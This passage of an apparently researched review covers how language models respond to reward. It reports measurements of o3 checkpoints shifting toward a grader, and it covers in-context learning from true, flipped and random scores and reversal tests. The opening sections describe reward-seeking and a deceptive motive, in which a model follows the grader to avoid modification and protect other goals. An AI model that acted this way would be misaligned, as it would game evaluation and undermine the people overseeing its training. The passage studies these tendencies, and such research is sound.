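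The prompt method worked on models that the researchers had instructed to favour a particular authority, and it detected a shift towards the grader at both the early and the late o3 checkpoints. But the gaps didn't grow between the two checkpoints, and on many comparisons they shrank. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions in its prompt, which would reduce its gap regardless of what goal it pursued.

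The team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), says that in-context experiments are "bound to fail" as a reliable measurement. The paper's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that in-context experiments can detect reward-seeking but could not rank these checkpoints. Part of the case against these experiments is that their results disagree with the finetuning results, and that part depends on how far we trust the finetuning method.

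That method also calls for caution. The researchers had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, so if a new model showed no gap, they couldn't be sure whether it lacked the tendency or the finetuning had failed. The instilled facts also appeared more often in the reasoning of later o3 checkpoints, which might enlarge the gap. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend. But the trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

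A large gap also does not reveal the model's motive. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and protect some other goal, as in Hubinger's deceptive case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. The paper's definition deliberately covers both motives, because either would lead a model to follow the grader's preferences as long as the grader had power over it.

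## Reward flips in language models

Højmark and colleagues changed language models' beliefs about reward by finetuning them. Other researchers leave the weights fixed and put the rewards in the prompt. They give a model a task, score its attempt, and give it the task again with all its earlier attempts and scores in the prompt. Later attempts are often better. Because the weights are fixed, the improvement must come from the context, so these researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning, a term also used for recurrent meta-learners.

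A recurrent meta-learner trains on lifetimes of reward and usually receives reward as an input, whereas a language model learns mostly by predicting text. Developers often add reinforcement learning later, but that reward usually adjusts the weights without appearing in the model's input. So this training doesn't directly teach a model to increase a number that follows the word "Reward". The model has to infer the number's purpose from its instructions and from similar text. It also has much stronger priors than a small recurrent agent, so it may write a correct program on its first attempt, or detect an error in an earlier one, without a score.

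### Improvement from scored attempts

*Reward Is Enough* argues that language models learn from scores. Its method gives the model the task, the model's earlier attempts with their numerical scores, and an instruction either to try something different or to build on the highest-scoring attempts.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, and the same model, with a different prompt, scored each step from 0 (impossible) to 3 (sure). When the two instructions alternated, the model solved 90% of the problems at least once. It solved 49% with independent attempts, and 47% and 44% with Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model writes comments on its own work. The new method also did better than these alternatives in creative writing and in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation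 of school science experiments.

These gains don't show that the scores were responsible, because the model also received its old attempts and new instructions. One control set every score to zero, and another removed the scores and always asked the model for something different. Performance fell without the real scores, but neither control isolates their effect. In the Game of 24, a zero means that a step can't lead to a solution, so a record full of zeros is misleading rather than neutral. The other control changed the instruction as well as the scores. None of the five variants in the ablation study flipped or randomised the scores.

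Two further results suggest that the model does make some use of the scores. In the first, it wrote abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered them. It kept improving over 200 attempts while other methods levelled off. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the attempt, so longer attempts can also score higher unless their length is capped. The second result concerns attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to use. In the last 32 layers of a 32-billion-parameter model, 29% of the heads gave significantly more or less attention to attempts with high scores. But those attempts may also have been better written, and the heads could have responded to that instead.

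### Flipped, random and missing scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the missing controls. (The paper is also listed under the title *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*.) They used ScienceWorld and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the score is the share of tests that a program passes. The model received its earlier attempts with one of four kinds of score:

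- the true score $r$
- the flipped score, $r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r$, which makes the best attempt look like the worst
- a random score
- no score at all

In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, made 50 attempts at each coding problem and ten at each ScienceWorld task. Its memory grew as it made more attempts. With true scores, it clearly outperformed attempts made without memory, and it did about as well with random or missing scores. Flipped scores slightly reduced its performance on the coding problems, but it still did much better than without memory.

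The ScienceWorld prompt told the model to imitate attempts with high scores and avoid repeating those with low ones. If the model had followed this instruction, it should have copied its worst attempts when the scores were flipped.

The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from true scores. On HumanEval+, the test pass rate of the model's final programs was 3.7 percentage points higher with true scores than with none (95% confidence interval: −5.6 to 13.0).

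In the second experiment, the model received the same five attempts in every condition, and only their scores changed. Kwon and colleagues tested six models on 60 coding problems each and sorted the 360 model-problem pairs into three groups. A pair was reward-sensitive if true scores led to better results than random scores, flipped scores and no memory. It was reward-agnostic if true scores were better than no memory but no better than random scores, flipped scores or both. In the remaining pairs, true scores were no better than no memory.

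| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| All six | 213 | 133 | 14 |

The low count of 14 reward-sensitive pairs is weaker evidence of a small reward effect than it seems. If the scores made no difference and there were no ties, true scores would still come out best of the three kinds by chance in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or about 49. The actual number is far lower, probably because many results were tied and ties count as reward-agnostic. A problem that a model solves perfectly under all three kinds of score, for example, can't show any effect of reward. The near-identical averages in the first experiment are better evidence that the effect is small.

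### Copying attempts regardless of their score

Kwon and colleagues also measured whether a score changes how likely the model is to write the same program again. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B a memory $\mathcal{M}$ of ten attempts at a coding problem and calculated

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid \mathcal{M}) - \log \pi(\tau \mid \mathcal{M} \setminus \{\tau\})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to writing out attempt $\tau$, and the logarithms are averages per token (a word or part of one). The difference is positive if the model becomes more likely to write $\tau$ when $\tau$ is in its memory. The researchers also generated 500 programs per condition and counted how many matched $\tau$.

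| Prompt | $\Delta$, worst attempt | $\Delta$, best attempt | Copies of worst | Copies of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true scores | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, with the score of $\tau$ flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the worst attempt raised $\Delta$ by 0.416, which makes each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding scores changed $\Delta$ by at most 0.058, about 14% as much. These changes were in the direction expected from reinforcement learning, so the scores had some influence on the model.

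The 14% figure depends on which comparison is used. Switching from true to flipped scores changes $\Delta$ for the worst attempt by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing that attempt. Showing the best attempt raised the share of copies by 0.7 percentage points, and adding true scores raised it by another 1.2, so on this measure the scores had a larger effect than the attempt itself.

Moving the best attempt to the end of the memory had a larger effect, raising the share of copies from 3.0% to 13.2%. Labelling every attempt a failure barely reduced copying. With true scores, about 30% of the programs matched something in memory, and an instruction to try a different direction left this share almost unchanged.

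The attempts didn't have to be correct to help. On MBPP+, the model scored 0.25 with real attempts in its memory and 0.24 when each one contained an inserted error that stopped it from running. It scored only 0.12 with attempts at a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that an attempt helps by showing what a relevant answer looks like. This explanation fits the coding results better than the ScienceWorld results, where attempts at a different task were about as useful as the model's own history.

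### The same insensitivity can pass one test and fail another

Kwon and colleagues altered only the reward input. They changed the scores that the model received but still judged its new programs by the original tests. In the heart-and-trap world, the true rewards changed too, so an agent that followed the new rewards could recover.

Suppose a model's memory contains program A, which passes 90% of the tests, and program B, which passes 20%. The model has to submit one of them again. Flipping the scores changes A's apparent value from 0.9 to 0.1 and B's from 0.2 to 0.8. In an altered-input test, the true values stay the same. In the equivalent of a reward swap, the flipped scores become the true values, for example because the user now wants programs that fail the tests.

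| How the model chooses | Original scores | Only the shown scores flipped | True scores flipped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the program with the higher shown score | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Submits the program it already considers better | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Submits either program equally often | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A model that ignores scores looks robust when only the shown scores change, because its behaviour stays the same. When the true scores change too, the same behaviour is a failure to learn. The recurrent meta-learner that kept collecting hearts resembles the second case.

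Ignoring flipped scores can also be reasonable. Suppose a model assigns a 99.9% probability to a program being correct and a 1% probability to any reported result being wrong. If the program is reported to have failed, the odds that it is correct fall from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the model should still submit it. Kwon and colleagues don't determine whether their models failed to interpret the scores or overrode them in this way. But the copying results suggest that good judgement isn't the whole explanation, because a model that could judge programs without the scores should have avoided its worst attempts.

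### Flipped labels and tasks without a prior

Kwon and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on in-context learning from labelled examples. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that language models still benefited from examples in the prompt when the labels were random. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the kind of input and the format of the answer. In 2023, however, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models could learn from flipped labels that smaller models mostly ignored. Larger models may also learn from flipped rewards, but Kwon and colleagues did not test any model known to have more than 100 billion parameters, or any trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. Their conclusions also apply only to raw attempts. When the model received written summaries of what had gone wrong instead, it repeated the earlier programs less often than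 it did without any memory. In ScienceWorld, it did about as well with summaries as with raw attempts and true scores.

An earlier study, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rewards. The researchers asked models to classify short texts, such as bank customers' questions with 77 possible labels. After each answer, they told the model in words whether it was right, but never gave it the correct label. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bank questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When the researchers removed or inverted the feedback, the models gained almost nothing from their earlier answers.

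Part of the difference may come from how these models received feedback. When Kwon and colleagues used words from "failure" to "success" instead of numbers in ScienceWorld, flipping the words hurt performance more than flipping the numbers did. Monea and colleagues' best methods kept only correct answers in memory, so reward determined which answers the model could imitate, and inverting it would fill the memory with wrong ones. Their simplest method kept every answer, and with it the models did not learn effectively even from true feedback.

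The tasks also differ in how much the model already knows. In a coding problem, the model can use its knowledge of Python to judge an attempt. Monea and colleagues removed this kind of help in one experiment by replacing the labels with arbitrary names such as "label5". On a task with 150 labels, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8%, about what guessing would achieve, to 27.6%. Without feedback, accuracy did not improve. Language models therefore seem able to learn from reward when they have no other information about the answer, at least if a program filters their memory. Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that models rely on reward much less when they already have a good idea of the answer.

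### Reversal tests

Reversal-learning tests are closer to the heart-and-trap swap because the correct choice changes. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes a test in which the model receives one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and chooses left or right. A correct choice earns $25 or $5, depending on the word, and a wrong one earns nothing. Later, the correct choices for all four words reverse without warning. The words have no meaning that could reveal the answer, so the model has to use the payments.

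After a reversal, a model that learns each word separately would have to make four mistakes, while a model that infers a general reversal can correct its choices for the other three words after the first mistake. Zeng and Wang found that accuracy on the next word was significantly above chance in 16.2% of sessions with open-weight models, and more often in larger models. Humans achieved this more often than the models.

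In the other sessions, accuracy recovered gradually, so the rewards still had an effect. On average, the untrained models chose correctly 45% of the time on the first word after the mistake and 71% of the time by the end of the measured trials.

When Zeng and Wang finetuned the models on records of similar tasks, the share of sessions with immediate generalisation rose to 76.1%. Practice on changing rewards made the models adapt faster, as it did for the recurrent networks that Jane Wang and colleagues trained on reversals. It probably also taught the models that all four choices reverse together. If only one had reversed, that knowledge would have caused mistakes on the other three.

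Results from other tests conflict. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the participant sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and is told only whether each choice is right. The rule changes several times without warning. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that all the models it tested were much less accurate than humans and could not use the feedback to infer the rule. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models except DeepSeek's made most of their errors by continuing to use an old rule, whereas most human errors were of other kinds. However, a learning model fitted to the participants' choices indicated that the language models responded more strongly to feedback than humans did. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) claims that models that can process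 images perform at human level on the test.

Sampling settings may explain some of the variation between studies. In a two-armed bandit from *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), where one arm was better, Gemini 2.5 switched arms after 1% of losses when its settings allowed little randomness and after 51% when they allowed a lot. Staying after a loss was often sensible in this task, but the same habit would reduce reward after a reversal.

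*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice when their tools stop working. The agents could schedule appointments with any of three interchangeable groups of tools, but only one group was reliable at a time. The reliable group changed without warning, and the agents could discover this only from failed calls. When a group became reliable for the first time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite didn't use it at all in 57% of turns. GPT-5.5 completed the task in 87% of turns, but mostly by calling several groups at once. This was a reasonable way to cope with unreliable tools, since the extra calls didn't count against completion.

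Ye's main score multiplies the shares of calls that go to the reliable group after each change, so calling several groups lowers it. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14. When Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had last worked and to change groups after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models improved only slightly. GPT-5.5's low score without the instruction therefore doesn't show that it couldn't follow feedback. Its high score with the instruction doesn't show that it has a general update rule either, because the instruction itself describes a win-stay, lose-shift strategy.
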